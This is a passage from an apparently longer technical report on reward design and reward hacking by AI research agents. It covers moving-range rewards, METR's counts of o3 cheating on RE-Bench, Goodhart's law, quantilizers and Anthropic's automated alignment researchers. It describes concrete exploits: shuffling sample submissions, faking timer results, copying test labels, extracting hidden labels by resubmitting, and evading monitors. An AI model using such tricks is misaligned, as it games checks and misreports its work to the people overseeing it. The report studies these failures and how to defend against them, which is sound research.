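| Qwen3-30B, untrained | 17.33 | 34.85% | 0.5573 |
| Frontis-MA1-30B | 21.67 | 53.03% | 0.7055 |
| GLM-4.7 | 21.33 | 51.52% | 0.6521 |

The 35B model's medal rate rose by 21 percentage points, with a standard error of roughly 6, so the improvement is very unlikely to be due to chance in the evaluation. What caused it is much less clear, because the developers report no results for a model trained only by imitation. If imitation alone had raised the 35B model to GLM-4.7's medal rate, it would account for 12 of the 21 points. The 30B model finished at about the same medal rate as GLM-4.7.

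Most of the 30B model's gain in HumanRank seems to come from submitting valid files more often, whereas the 35B model's working programs also got better. Invalid submissions have a HumanRank of zero, so dividing the average HumanRank by the share of valid submissions gives the average for the valid ones. That average rose from 0.65 to 0.78 for the 35B model, but only from 0.71 to 0.72 for the 30B model. The 30B model's extra valid submissions may have come from harder competitions, which would hide some improvement.

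The only published comparison of rewards tests the moving range and the entropic advantage together, so it can't separate their effects. Within groups, the best rewards during training were higher with this combination than with the developers' previous reward. The medal rates in the comparison also come from an earlier, simpler search system. The rise from 39.39% to 60.61% therefore can't be credited to the reward. A useful test would start from the model after imitation and train four versions, pairing a fixed or moving range with either GRPO's advantage or the entropic one. The calculations above suggest that the moving range would help more with GRPO's advantage than with the entropic one.

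### Shuffled submissions

In early experiments, mostly with smaller models, the reward on difficult tasks soon levelled off at a very low value. The developers found that the models were exploiting the grader. One typical trick was to randomly shuffle the answers in the sample submission file and submit the result. The file was valid, so it earned some reward without any machine learning.

The developers now have another language model, o3-mini, inspect each program before it runs. If o3-mini detects reward hacking, the program never runs and earns −0.5. The developers don't report how often o3-mini misses reward hacking or flags a legitimate program.

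The entropic advantage weakens this penalty. An advantage can't fall below −1, and the crash in the earlier example was already at −0.95. In such a group, training would discourage a flagged program only slightly more than a crash, even though the flagged program's reward is half a point lower.

The moving range also has no absolute standard of quality. If the only valid submissions on a hard task were shuffled files that the judge missed, their scores would define the range, and the highest-scoring one would get 1. A fixed range would at least show that its score was poor.

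An objective that favours the maximum needs a more reliable check for hacks, because a single undetected hack with an excellent score has much more influence on training. In the earlier group where one rollout copied the test labels, GRPO on the normalized score gave that rollout an advantage of 1.55 and still slightly encouraged the honest rollout that won a gold medal. Without clipping, the entropic objective gives them advantages of 10.7 and −0.58, so it discourages the honest rollout.

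### Training on the average and the loss of variety

*Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (Si, Yang and colleagues, January 2026) examined how training on experiment results changes an agent's ideas. Qwen3-30B proposed research ideas in words, another model turned them into code, and the experiment's result was the reward for ordinary GRPO. The two tasks were to improve the training of a small language model within 25 minutes and to improve the training of a model on maths problems. Each group for the first task contained 128 ideas, which ran on up to 1,024 GPUs at once.

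The average reward rose from 0.194 to 0.246 on the first task and from 0.253 to 0.343 on the second. The best reward in each round fluctuated without a clear upward trend. On the first task, two simple ideas, replacing one normalization method with another and averaging the model's weights over training, accounted for 51 of the 128 ideas at the start and 119 near the end. The model's reasoning before each idea also became much shorter. Ideas that followed longer reasoning failed more often, probably because they were more complicated.

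The reward on the first task was the reciprocal of the loss, with 0 for a failed experiment. The baseline code had a loss of 3.255, for a reward of 0.307. The best idea that Si and colleagues found with a separate search method, using stronger models, had a loss of 3.141, which would give a reward of 0.318. Although the reward was continuous, the gap between a failure and the baseline was 27 times the gap between the baseline and that best idea. An ambitious idea that could reach 3.141 would have to run successfully more than 96% of the time to get a higher average reward than a safe idea that always matches the baseline.

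If every working idea had only matched the baseline, the rise in average reward would mean the share of working ideas rose from 63% to 80%. Much of what the agent learned may therefore have been how to propose ideas that run.

A moving range addresses this problem. If the baseline were the 16th-best score so far and 3.141 were the best, the safe idea would earn 0.2 and the ambitious one 1, so the ambitious idea would have to work only one time in five to earn as much on average. Nobody appears to have tried this on the same task. Si and colleagues tried penalizing ideas repeated from the previous round. The penalty kept the ideas varied, but the results were not markedly better, which suggests that variety alone isn't enough.

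*REI* (2026) reports a similar narrowing in recommender systems, where training concentrated an agent's ideas on a few families of methods. Changing the loss function can raise the score immediately, while modelling a user's several interests may raise it less at first and more after further work. Threshold rewards don't prevent this narrowing either. *Differential Smoothing Mitigates Sharpening and Improves LLM Reasoning* (2025) analyses the same loss of variety with yes-or-no rewards, where a model converges on a few correct solutions and rarely produces the others.

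Weighting the best results more heavily gives a risky idea credit for its rare successes, but it also pushes the agent quickly towards whatever is best at the moment. *CURIO* (2026) warns that a larger $\beta$ may reduce exploration of directions that score poorly now but are promising. The Frontis-MA1 developers try to preserve variety by choosing which programs the agent starts from. During training, they favour programs that scored well, programs whose revisions had widely varying rewards, and programs that the agent has used less often.

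### A bar at the best known result

A developer who wants discoveries could go further and pay only for beating the best known result. This threshold becomes harder with every success. Suppose an agent has stopped improving, so that its scores are random draws from a fixed distribution without ties. After $N$ earlier programs, the chance that a new group of 16 contains a record is

$$\frac{16}{N+16}$$

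because the best of all $N+16$ programs is equally likely to be any of them. After 160 programs the chance is 9%, and after 1,600 it is 1%. Nearly every group would then give no training signal.

Frontis-MA1's range is a more lenient version of this bar, because a program only has to come close to the 16th-best score to earn a reward. If the scores are normally distributed and the history keeps every successful program, about 95% of groups would contain a program inside the range after 160 programs, but only about 26% would after 1,600. In the remaining groups, every program would earn 0, including those that worked. The moving range therefore gives a strong signal while the agent is improving, but the signal becomes sparse if the agent stalls on a task for a long time. Dropping old scores from the history would prevent this, but it would also reward the agent for results it has already surpassed.

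### What a reward of 0.8 means

In the first example, the range ran from 0.79 to 0.84 and a reward of 0.8 meant a score of 0.83. Suppose that a few weeks later the best score is 0.90 and the 16th best is 0.88. The range now runs from 0.875 to 0.90, so a reward of 0.8 means a score of 0.895, and the program that scored 0.83 would get no reward. The average reward could stay flat or fall while the agent was getting much better.

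This makes the reward nearly useless for monitoring progress. The developers therefore also compute the reward with the fixed range, and use that version for logging and for choosing starting programs.

The shifting scale does less harm to the training itself, because all programs in a group share the same range. It would cause more trouble with PPO, whose second network would have to keep relearning to predict rewards as the scale changed. Rewards also stop being comparable across tasks. A reward of 0.8 means a program came close to the agent's own record, which could be a gold medal on one task and worse than the median human entry on another.

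## RE-Bench and the exploitation of scores

RE-Bench, a research-engineering benchmark released in 2024, has fixed anchors, unlike Frontis-MA1, and its scores have no upper limit. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, built it to evaluate agents rather than train them. Its tests have since produced some of the most detailed counts of how often research agents cheat.

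RE-Bench has seven tasks, and *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) rates each at eight hours of human work. They include speeding up a GPU kernel, speeding up a script that fine-tunes a language model, and writing a program that gets a model to solve coding-contest problems. On each task, the starting solution scores 0 and an expert's reference solution scores 1.

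On the two tasks that measure runtime, RE-Bench takes the logarithm of the time before normalizing. If the starting solution takes $t_{\text{start}}$, the reference takes $t_{\text{ref}}$ and the agent's solution takes $t$, the score is

$$r = \frac{\ln(t_{\text{start}}/t)}{\ln(t_{\text{start}}/t_{\text{ref}})}$$

Suppose the starting solution takes 100 seconds and the reference takes 25. Each halving of the time then adds 0.5 to the score, so 50 seconds scores 0.5 and 12.5 seconds scores 1.5. Two other tasks measure a language model's loss. For these, RE-Bench uses the logarithm of the amount by which the loss exceeds 1.5, so a reduction of the same size counts for more as the loss approaches 1.5.

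The logarithm gives little protection against fake speed-ups. An agent that manipulates the timer to record one millisecond scores 8.3 on this example task, far above any plausible honest result.

### Cheating by o3

METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) focuses mainly on o3, a reasoning model from OpenAI. METR ran o3 on RE-Bench and on HCAST, a larger set of software tasks. Many HCAST tasks are pass-fail, and none has a maximum score above 1. The table gives METR's counts for each task where it found reward hacking.

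| Task | Runs | Runs with reward hacking | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench: fine-tuning script | 21 | 21 | 100% |
| RE-Bench: coding contests | 28 | 12 | 43% |
| RE-Bench: GPU kernel | 24 | 6 | 25% |
| **RE-Bench total** | **128** | **39** | **30%** |
| HCAST: hiding data in number lists | 18 | 6 | 33% |
| HCAST: file recovery | 6 | 2 | 33% |
| **HCAST total** | **1,087** | **8** | **0.7%** |

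The RE-Bench total excludes one of the seven tasks, which restricts the operations a model may use. o3 often used forbidden operations on that task, but METR couldn't tell whether it was cheating or had forgotten the rule. METR says reward hacking was more than 43 times as common on RE-Bench as on HCAST, but the unrounded counts give a ratio of 41.

In most of the RE-Bench exploits, the model either took an answer that the grader or an earlier computation had already produced, or interfered with the code that timed or checked the result. o3 seems to have understood that this was not what the user wanted. After it planned one such exploit, METR asked it ten times whether the plan followed the user's intention, and it answered no every time.

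Telling o3 not to cheat made little difference. METR tried five versions of the prompt on the fine-tuning script, with 20 runs each, and recorded how often o3's first response included a plan to cheat. It did in 80% of runs with the original prompt, and in the same share when the prompt added "Please do not cheat." The rates for the other three versions were between 70% and 95%. With 20 runs, a rate of 80% has a standard error of about 9 points, so the experiment could have missed a modest effect, but it would probably have detected a change that made cheating rare.

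People who attempted the same tasks had a financial incentive to score well, but METR knows of only one who cheated in a comparable way. METR adds that they had simpler ways to cheat, such as starting their clock late, and occasionally used them.

### Did the continuous score cause it?

The counts are weak evidence that unbounded scoring explains the gap between RE-Bench and HCAST, although an unbounded score rewards bigger exploits more.

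o3 received no reward for its scores on either set. METR treats the cheating as a habit o3 learned in training, presumably on similar tasks. The gap therefore can't show that training on a continuous score produces more cheating than training on a threshold. At most, it could show that a model with this habit cheats more readily when a task has an open-ended score.

Even that is uncertain, because the two sets of tasks differ in other ways. On RE-Bench, o3 could read the whole scoring function. METR suggests that this made the function easier to bypass and may also have prompted o3 to try. RE-Bench tasks may also be harder, and METR used different agent software for them.

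METR also searched for cheating differently on the two benchmarks. On RE-Bench, it looked for suspiciously high scores and then read every run on the three tasks where it had found an exploit. Looking for high scores doesn't work on HCAST, where an exploit can't score higher than an honest success, so METR had another model flag suspicious runs and checked those by hand. When METR tried both methods on RE-Bench runs by an older model, the search for high scores found three cases, and the monitoring model found two of those and two others. If the monitoring model also caught two thirds of the cases on HCAST, the true count would be 12 instead of 8. Even if it missed nine in ten, the HCAST rate would be about 7%, so differences in detection alone probably don't explain the gap between the benchmarks.

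All 39 RE-Bench cases came from three tasks. METR found none in the 55 runs on the other RE-Bench tasks, which also had continuous scores, although it didn't read all of those runs. The eight HCAST cases came from two groups of tasks. Among the tasks and task groups with at least one known case, 53% of RE-Bench runs and 33% of HCAST runs involved cheating. This comparison selects tasks by their outcome, so it can't measure the effect of the score's shape. But it suggests that much of the overall gap between the two benchmarks comes from how many tasks had an exploit that o3 noticed.

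Cheating by o3 was not consistently more common on tasks where the score had no limit. It cheated in 43% of runs on the coding-contest task, where a program can't solve more than 100% of the problems, and in 25% on the kernel task, where a fake runtime can raise the score indefinitely. The difference between those two rates could be due to chance. On the fine-tuning script task, which is also scored by runtime, o3 cheated in every run.

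A brief search found no controlled comparison of cheating rates under threshold and continuous rewards on the same tasks. Such an experiment would train copies of one model on the same tasks, with the same visible grader and known flaws, and vary only how raw scores are converted to rewards. Distinguishing a 30% cheating rate from a 20% rate would take about 290 rollouts per reward type. Each type would also need several training runs, since a model might discover an exploit by luck in any one run.

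The closest experiment is *SpecBench* (2026), which measures cheating by coding agents as the gap between their pass rates on tests they can see and on held-out tests. It varies the agent and the search strategy but not the shape of the reward. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, passed nearly all the visible tests under each of three search strategies, but its held-out pass rate was 43 to 48 percentage points lower. A pass rate can't exceed 100%, so a bounded score evidently doesn't prevent a large gap.

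### Cheating on pass-fail tasks in 2026

Later evaluations show that pass-fail scoring can also be very sensitive to cheating. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long people take to do tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. To calculate it, Kwa and colleagues convert every result into a pass or a fail. On RE-Bench, which has a continuous scale, the cutoff for a pass is the average score of people who worked for seven to nine hours.

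In June 2026, METR (2026) reported testing OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on an updated version of the time-horizon tasks. The model had the highest detected cheating rate of any public model METR had evaluated with the same agent software. Some of its exploits extracted information about hidden tests or expected answers. The estimated time horizon depended almost entirely on how METR scored the runs with detected cheating.

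| Treatment of detected cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5–40 hours |
| Leave out the runs | 71 hours | 13–11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR considers none of these a robust measurement. Converting scores to passes and fails limited how much any one exploit could add, but an exploit still turned a failure into a full pass, often on a long task that strongly affects the estimate. Excluding the runs with exploits removed all the data for several of those long tasks.

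METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed the risks of AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, the full report found that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat, whether or not it succeeded, in about 80% of its attempts at an early version of MirrorCode, a set of coding tasks.

Rogero also describes an audit by the code editor company Cursor of 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 on SWE-bench Pro. Each bug fix on this benchmark either passes the tests or fails. An auditing model judged that 63% of the successful fixes came from finding a known solution instead of working one out. Whether looking up a fix counts as cheating depends on the rules, but it isn't the ability the benchmark was meant to measure. Pass-fail scoring alone doesn't keep such behaviour as rare as HCAST's 0.7%.

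Task difficulty may affect cheating more than the shape of the score does. Rogero cites a benchmark by Kunvar Thaman in which models that didn't cheat on standard tasks sometimes cheated on harder versions, and says METR found something similar in 2026. The evidence is mixed on whether more capable models cheat more often.

### Fifty tries at a worthless change

An agent can also earn reward for nothing without touching the grader. Suppose it makes a change that has no effect, and measures the result with normally distributed noise that has a standard deviation of 1 point. A threshold reward pays for a measured gain of at least 2 points. A single measurement passes 2.3% of the time. If the agent keeps trying new random seeds and submits its best result, the chance of at least one pass in $n$ tries is

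$$1 - (1 - 0.0228)^n$$

which is 68% for 50 tries. A continuous score has no bar to pass, but the best of 50 measurements will read about +2.25 on average. The table compares this worthless change with a real improvement of 1 point.

| Tries | Worthless: chance of passing | Worthless: best reading | Real: chance of passing | Real: best reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.3% | 0.00 | 16% | 1.00 |
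| 10 | 21% | 1.54 | 82% | 2.54 |
| 50 | 68% | 2.25 | Over 99.9% | 3.25 |
| 200 | 99% | 2.75 | Over 99.9% | 3.75 |

Both rewards fail if one agent reruns its experiment and keeps the best score while another runs its experiment only once. The worthless change, tried 50 times, has a 68% chance of passing the threshold, compared with 16% for the real improvement tried once. On the continuous scale, their expected scores are 2.25 and 1.00. Training on either reward would therefore teach the agent to rerun experiments rather than improve them.

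If both changes get the same number of tries, the real improvement stays exactly 1 point ahead under the continuous score however long the search lasts, while its advantage under the threshold nearly disappears by 200 tries.

Raising the threshold to +3 cuts the chance that the worthless change passes at least once in 50 tries to 6.5%, but the real improvement would then pass a single measurement only 2.3% of the time. It is better to take a new measurement of the final submission, as AI4AI-Bench does by rerunning the agent's code. At the original threshold, the worthless change then passes 2.3% of the time and scores 0 on average, regardless of how many tries came before. This only works if the agent can't see the new result and submit again.

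Averaging four measurements per try also helps, because it halves the standard deviation to 0.5 points. The best of 50 tries then scores about +1.12, and the chance that any of them reaches +2 is below 0.2%. But those 50 tries need 200 measurements, which takes a lot of compute if each one involves training a model.

### Four kinds of Goodhart's law

Lucky seeds and a tampered timer both raise a score without improving the work, but a developer must handle them differently. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms that can make a measure diverge from the goal behind it. The last column gives examples for research agents.

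| Kind | Mechanism | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Selecting for a high measure also selects for noise | Submitting the luckiest of 50 seeds |
| Extremal | At extreme values, the measure no longer tracks the goal as it did before | Trusting a runtime that no real program could achieve |
| Causal | An intervention breaks the link between measure and goal | A developer tuning a model to the test set |
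| Adversarial | Another party with different aims exploits the measure | A trained agent replacing the grader's checks |

In their basic model of selection, a regulator can't see the goal $G$, so it accepts any state whose measured value $M$ is at least some cutoff $c$. This threshold is enough to produce the regressional and extremal effects, so a developer who replaces a continuous score with a pass mark still faces both.

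Manheim and Garrabrant write that the regressional effect "cannot be avoided". *Embedded Agency* (2019), which discusses the same four kinds, says it is the easiest to beat, by applying Bayes' rule. Both claims can be true, because the gap between measured and true improvement is always there, but a developer who knows the size of the noise can predict it and correct for it. For example, if true improvements and noise are both normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of 1, the expected true improvement is half the measured one.

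The extremal effect is harder to predict. Suppose a developer collects 10,000 submissions. In 9,990 of them, true improvement and noise follow the distributions just described. The other ten exploit the grader and are worth nothing, and their scores are spread evenly between 0 and 10. The expected true improvement then depends on the measured score as follows.

| Measured score | Chance that the submission is honest | Expected true improvement |
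|---|---|---|
| 2 | 99.9% | 1.00 |
| 4 | 98% | 1.96 |
| 5 | 84% | 2.11 |
| 6 | 26% | 0.77 |
| 7 | 1% | 0.05 |

Halving the measured value works almost perfectly up to a score of 4 but is useless by 7, because nearly every submission with such a score is an exploit. The developer could not have predicted this from the scores below 4.

The distribution of errors matters more than their average size. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) proves that the effect of optimizing a measure further depends on the tail of the discrepancy between the measure and the goal. If the tail is long, meaning that very large errors are not especially rare, optimizing the measure can damage the goal. Exploits add a long tail to ordinary retraining noise, which probably has a short tail by itself.

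### What a cap removes

A cap makes the reward constant above some score, so inflating the score beyond that point earns no extra reward. In the example with 10,000 submissions, a cap at 4 would give the same maximum reward to about 29 of them, of which roughly 23 would be honest and 6 would be exploits. Their average true improvement would be about 1.8. Without a cap, the highest-scoring submission would almost certainly be an exploit with no true improvement.

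A bounded scale can have a similar effect without discarding all differences between top results. *MLS-Bench* (2026) gives the worst baseline 0 and the best baseline 0.5 on a scale that ends at 1. An honest result can still score higher than the best baseline, but an impossibly good one can score at most twice as high as that baseline.

The reply to the argument for caps is that an agent may exploit the grader to make sure of reaching the cap. Suppose an agent finishes its honest work and can then tamper with the grader. Tampering succeeds half the time and otherwise leaves the honest result in place. Let $p$ be the chance that the honest work succeeds, and $d$ the chance that the developer detects the tampering and sets the reward to zero. If every success earns 1, tampering raises the expected reward when

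$$(1-d)\left(0.5 + 0.5\,p\right) > p$$

Suppose there is no cap, and a successful exploit earns 8.3, like the fake runtime in the RE-Bench example, while an honest success still earns 1. The table shows how often the developer would have to catch tampering for it to earn no more on average than honest work.

| Chance that honest work succeeds | Detection needed with a cap | Detection needed without a cap |
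|---|---|---|
| 95% | 2.6% | 79% |
| 10% | 82% | 98% |

On the easy task, the cap makes a big difference because the agent has little to gain from the exploit and would risk a nearly certain reward. On the hard task, even a capped exploit is worth much more than the honest attempt. A cap therefore works best on tasks the agent can probably solve honestly. This fits the reports of more cheating on harder tasks, although those reports didn't vary the cap.

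The detection rate may also fall as training continues. METR warns that penalizing a model whenever a monitor catches it cheating also rewards the model for cheating in ways the monitor misses. METR suggests using the monitor to find flaws in the grader and fixing them, which removes the exploit without teaching the model to hide it.

Caps can make those flaws harder to find. METR discovered many of the RE-Bench exploits because their scores were implausibly high, and HCAST's ceiling removes that clue. If a developer caps the reward but records the raw score, existing exploits will still stand out. They may become less obvious as training continues, though, because the agent gets the same reward for claiming a good runtime as for claiming an impossible one.

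### Satisficing and quantilizers

A cap is meant to make the agent settle for a good result instead of pursuing an extreme one. Decision theorists call this satisficing, which means choosing an action whose expected utility meets some minimum. A threshold reward doesn't by itself produce a satisficer. A satisficer that requires at least a 90% chance of passing would accept a plan with a 95% chance. But reinforcement learning keeps increasing the expected reward, so it favours any change that raises the chance from 95% to 99%, including tampering with the grader.

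Real satisficers have a related problem. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains that maximizing can be a very effective way to satisfice, so a satisficing agent might build a maximizer to do its task. Any plan that meets the minimum is acceptable to the agent, and an extreme plan meets it easily.

Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed the quantilizer to avoid this. A quantilizer starts from a base distribution of ordinary actions, such as those a person would be likely to take. It ranks them by expected utility and picks at random from the top fraction $q$, which is the top 1% when $q = 0.01$.

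This limits how much more often it can choose a harmful action than the base distribution does. Write $\gamma(a)$ for the probability of action $a$ under the base distribution. The quantilizer removes the actions outside the top fraction and rescales the rest, so its probability of choosing $a$ is at most $\gamma(a)/q$. If each action has a cost $C(a)$ that is never negative, then

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{quantilizer}}[C] \le \frac{1}{q}\,\mathbb{E}_{\gamma}[C]$$

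The developer doesn't need to know which actions are harmful. In the example with 10,000 submissions, exploits make up 0.1% of the base distribution, so picking at random from the top 1% by measured score gives at most a 10% chance of an exploit. The actual chance is about 7%, compared with nearly 100% when picking the single highest score.

The guarantee depends on the base distribution. If its samples came from o3 on the fine-tuning script, where METR saw cheating in every run, the quantilizer would always choose an exploit. MIRI also notes that quantilizers do badly in repeated games and when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility.

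Repeated training can also make an exploit more common. Yang and colleagues' STaR runs on the pizza task trained the agent to imitate its own better attempts. If STaR keeps the top half and the model learns to reproduce that half exactly, one round works like a quantilizer with $q = 0.5$ and can at most double the frequency of an exploit. If the next round starts from the newly trained model, the limit doubles again. After ten rounds it is $2^{10} = 1{,}024$, so an exploit that began in one attempt in a thousand could end up in nearly all of them. Sampling every round from the original model would keep the limit at two, but the agent couldn't build on what it had learned.

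## Gap-recovered scores in automated alignment research

Alignment research tries to make AI systems behave as their developers intend, and few of its questions have a leaderboard. A grader can measure how fast a kernel runs, but nobody can yet test a plan for supervising systems smarter than people, because people couldn't reliably grade those systems' answers. Human reviewers usually judge the work instead, but their approval can become a less reliable measure of quality once agents are optimized for it (Goodhart's law). *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis and colleagues, 2026) argues that optimization would concentrate an agent's mistakes among those that reviewers are least likely to catch.

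A few subtasks do produce a number. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) describes an agent that fine-tunes models to lower their failure rate on problems such as political bias. But in *Automated alignment runs are hard to study*, researchers at Arcadia Impact found that their metrics often didn't capture the intent of an alignment question, and that agents told to raise a score sometimes cheated blatantly. Two experiments that Anthropic published in April and August 2026 show in more detail what agents do with such scores.

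### Performance gap recovered

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, found a way to study the supervision problem with existing models. A weak model plays the part of the human supervisor and labels the training data, often wrongly. A stronger model then trains on those labels. Performance gap recovered (PGR) measures how much of the strong model's ability survives the poor teaching:

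$$\text{PGR} = \frac{s_{\text{result}} - s_{\text{weak}}}{s_{\text{strong}} - s_{\text{weak}}}$$

Here $s_{\text{weak}}$ is the weak model's score, $s_{\text{result}}$ is the strong model's score when trained on weak labels, and $s_{\text{strong}}$ is the strong model's score when trained on correct labels. A PGR of 0 means the strong model did no better than the weak one, and a PGR of 1 means it did as well as it does with correct labels. *Discrepancies are Virtue* (2025) notes that PGR usually falls between 0 and 1, though the formula doesn't clip it to that range. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap when it learned language tasks from a GPT-2-level model.

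PGR is the normalized score from the start of the report, but both of its anchors come from experiments and so contain noise. Suppose the weak model scores 60%, the strong model 80% and the result is 70%. The gap is 20 points and PGR is 0.50. If the weak model instead scores 70%, the strong model 72% and the result is 71%, PGR is still 0.50, but the gap is only 2 points. The table shows how PGR changes when one measurement is off by one point.

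| Error | PGR, 20-point gap | PGR, 2-point gap |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Weak model measured 1 point too high | 0.47 | 0.00 |
| Strong model measured 1 point too low | 0.53 | 1.00 |
| Result measured 1 point too high | 0.55 | 1.00 |

If each of the three scores has independent noise with standard deviation $\sigma$, and PGR is $g$, then for small errors the standard deviation of PGR is about

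$$\frac{\sigma}{s_{\text{strong}} - s_{\text{weak}}}\sqrt{1 + g^2 + (1-g)^2}$$

At $g = 0.5$, one point of noise makes $g$ uncertain by 0.06 with the 20-point gap and by roughly 0.6 with the 2-point gap. As $g$ approaches 1, errors in the weak anchor stop mattering, and errors in the strong anchor matter as much as errors in the result.

If the developer keeps the same anchors throughout a search, errors in the anchors don't change which method scores higher, as long as the strong anchor stays above the weak one. But these errors do distort the reported score and comparisons between datasets.

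### Nine agents searching for a higher PGR

*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) describes how nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, worked on this problem. The weak teacher had 0.5 billion parameters and the student had 4 billion. The researchers chose this pair partly because the gap between them was large. The main task was to predict which of two chatbot replies people would prefer. Each agent ran experiments in its own sandbox, shared findings on a forum and sent predictions to a remote server, which returned the PGR. The agents could submit any number of times.

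Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers and reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 within five days, using 800 agent-hours and about $18,000 of computing and model calls. However, the agents could invent new methods instead of only tuning known ones. They also used more hours than the 112 that two people would work in a week at eight hours a day.

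Each agent began with a different, deliberately vague direction. When Wen and colleagues left these directions out, the agents soon converged on a few ideas, such as training the student on its own predictions. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), they still reached almost three times the human PGR, so their score was below 0.7. Si and colleagues found that an agent's ideas narrowed similarly when they trained it on experiment results, but Claude's ideas narrowed without such training.

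PGR was used to guide the agents' search and select the winning methods, but not to update Claude's weights. The experiment therefore shows how far an agent can get when it can see a graded score, but not how training on PGR would affect an agent.

### Transfer to other data and a production model

Wen and colleagues then applied two of the agents' methods to tasks that involve judging whether a maths answer or a program is correct. They allowed new settings but no changes to the methods. The best method reached 0.94 on maths and 0.47 on coding, where its score was about twice the human baseline. The other reached 0.75 on maths but made the student worse on coding, where the untrained student's guesses, which the method relied on, were poor.

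A trial on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training software, produced a gain of 0.5 points, which is within the noise. Anthropic calls the method in this trial the agents' most effective one, but in their own write-up, the researchers identify it as a method that estimates how likely each weak label is to be wrong and corrects the labels accordingly. That method had a PGR of 0.78, so the trial provides little evidence about the method that scored 0.97. Wen and colleagues suspect that the signal from the production model was too weak because they asked it only for a one-token choice between two replies.

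### How the agents exploited the score

On the maths task, one agent noticed that the most common answer to each problem was usually right, and had the student choose that answer. On the coding task, agents ran the programs against tests they had written. Both shortcuts bypass the weak teacher, so they raise PGR without improving supervision. A separate test set with a different mix of problems didn't expose such shortcuts, because the same patterns held there. Wen and colleagues therefore used only the chat task for the main search.

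Agents also extracted test labels from the server by changing one prediction, resubmitting and checking whether PGR rose. Suppose the test set has 1,000 items and the gap is 20 percentage points. One more correct prediction raises accuracy by 0.001 and PGR by 0.005, which is visible if the server reports three decimal places. A server that returned only "pass" or "fail" would reveal the label only if the submission was so close to the cutoff that one prediction could change the result. A graded score therefore makes labels easier to extract, though it also gives the agent more information about its research.

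The gain from this trick was probably small, since agents used it on the five items they were least sure of, which were worth at most 0.025 in this example. Choosing lucky random seeds may have inflated the scores more, because some agents picked the best seed on the test set and used the resulting model to train the next one. The score of 0.94 on maths suggests that selection doesn't explain most of the 0.97.

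Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was about ten over hundreds of hours of work. With looser limits, the agents budgeted their submissions and used the same tricks. Anthropic says the researchers detected and disqualified the hacked entries.

### A graded score for ten alignment failures

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) describes an experiment in which agents tried to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour, one at a time. These included deception, jailbreaks (harmful requests worded to get past a model's refusals) and sycophancy (giving in to a user who is wrong). For each one, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 wrote methods that trained a small open model for about 30 minutes on one GPU. The agents submitted the trained model instead of its predictions and never saw the test questions, so they could not raise their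 scores by flipping individual answers.

Three to five benchmarks measure each failure. On each one, the score is the share of the distance to perfection that the method closes:

$$\text{closed} = \frac{\text{score} - \text{baseline}}{1 - \text{baseline}}$$

The baseline is the untrained model's score. The scale's upper anchor has no noise, unlike PGR's but like AI4AI-Bench's. Chen and colleagues use only benchmarks on which the untrained model scores below 0.9, so the anchors are more than 0.1 apart. This reduces the small-gap problem but does not remove it. Near a baseline of 0.9, a score on a 200-question benchmark has a standard error of about 0.02, which becomes about 0.2 after rescaling.

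The agents try to raise the geometric mean of the fractions of the gap closed on each benchmark, which favours work on the weakest benchmark. Fractions of 0.8, 0.8 and 0.1 have a geometric mean of 0.40. Raising the 0.1 to 0.2 increases the mean to 0.50, while raising one of the others to 0.9 increases it only to 0.42. The whole score is zero if any benchmark stays at or below its baseline, so the graded score contains a threshold.

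No set score marks a failure as "mitigated". The best methods closed between 26% (sycophancy) and 96% (reward hacking) of the gap. If the pass mark had been 80%, only two of the ten best methods would have passed, and agents working on the other eight failures would have had no way to tell a promising method from a useless one. A graded score suits this work because partial progress is valuable and agents can use it to decide where to look next.

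A score on a single benchmark, however carefully graded, is a poor guide to how a method will do on others. When agents could see only one of the prompt-injection benchmarks, their best method closed 71% of the gap on that benchmark and 69%, 2% and −12% on three others. The score on the first benchmark gave no way to predict which of the others the method would help with.

Chen and colleagues also tested the main methods on a benchmark the agents never saw, where the top method beat the untrained model for all ten failures. They tested the methods again with Petri, an auditing tool in which one model generates difficult conversations and a judge rates the worst behaviour from 1 (safe) to 10.

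| Failure | Untrained | Median method | Winning method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deception | 7.5 | 5.4 | 5.7 |
| Prompt injection | 8.7 | 2.5 | 2.1 |

On these two failures, a method from the middle of the leaderboard was about as safe under audit as the winner, so an agent that stopped at the median would have lost almost nothing that the audit could measure. The benchmarks may have stopped tracking general behaviour by that point, or the small models may have had little room left to improve, but two failures are too few to tell which.

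Each measurement had a different job, and none of them updated Claude's weights.

| Measurement | Guided the search | Selected the result |
|---|---|---|
| PGR on the chat task | Yes | Yes |
| Share of safety gap closed | Yes | Yes |
| Capability check | Yes | Yes, as a veto |
| Held-out benchmark | No | Yes, among the leading methods |
| Petri, in the single-failure runs | No | No |

The agents wrote the training objectives that changed the small models' weights. In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 used Petri itself as the search score while building training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. After 60 hours, it had closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the released model. This comparison favours the agent because Petri was no longer an independent test.

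### The comparison with 28 researchers

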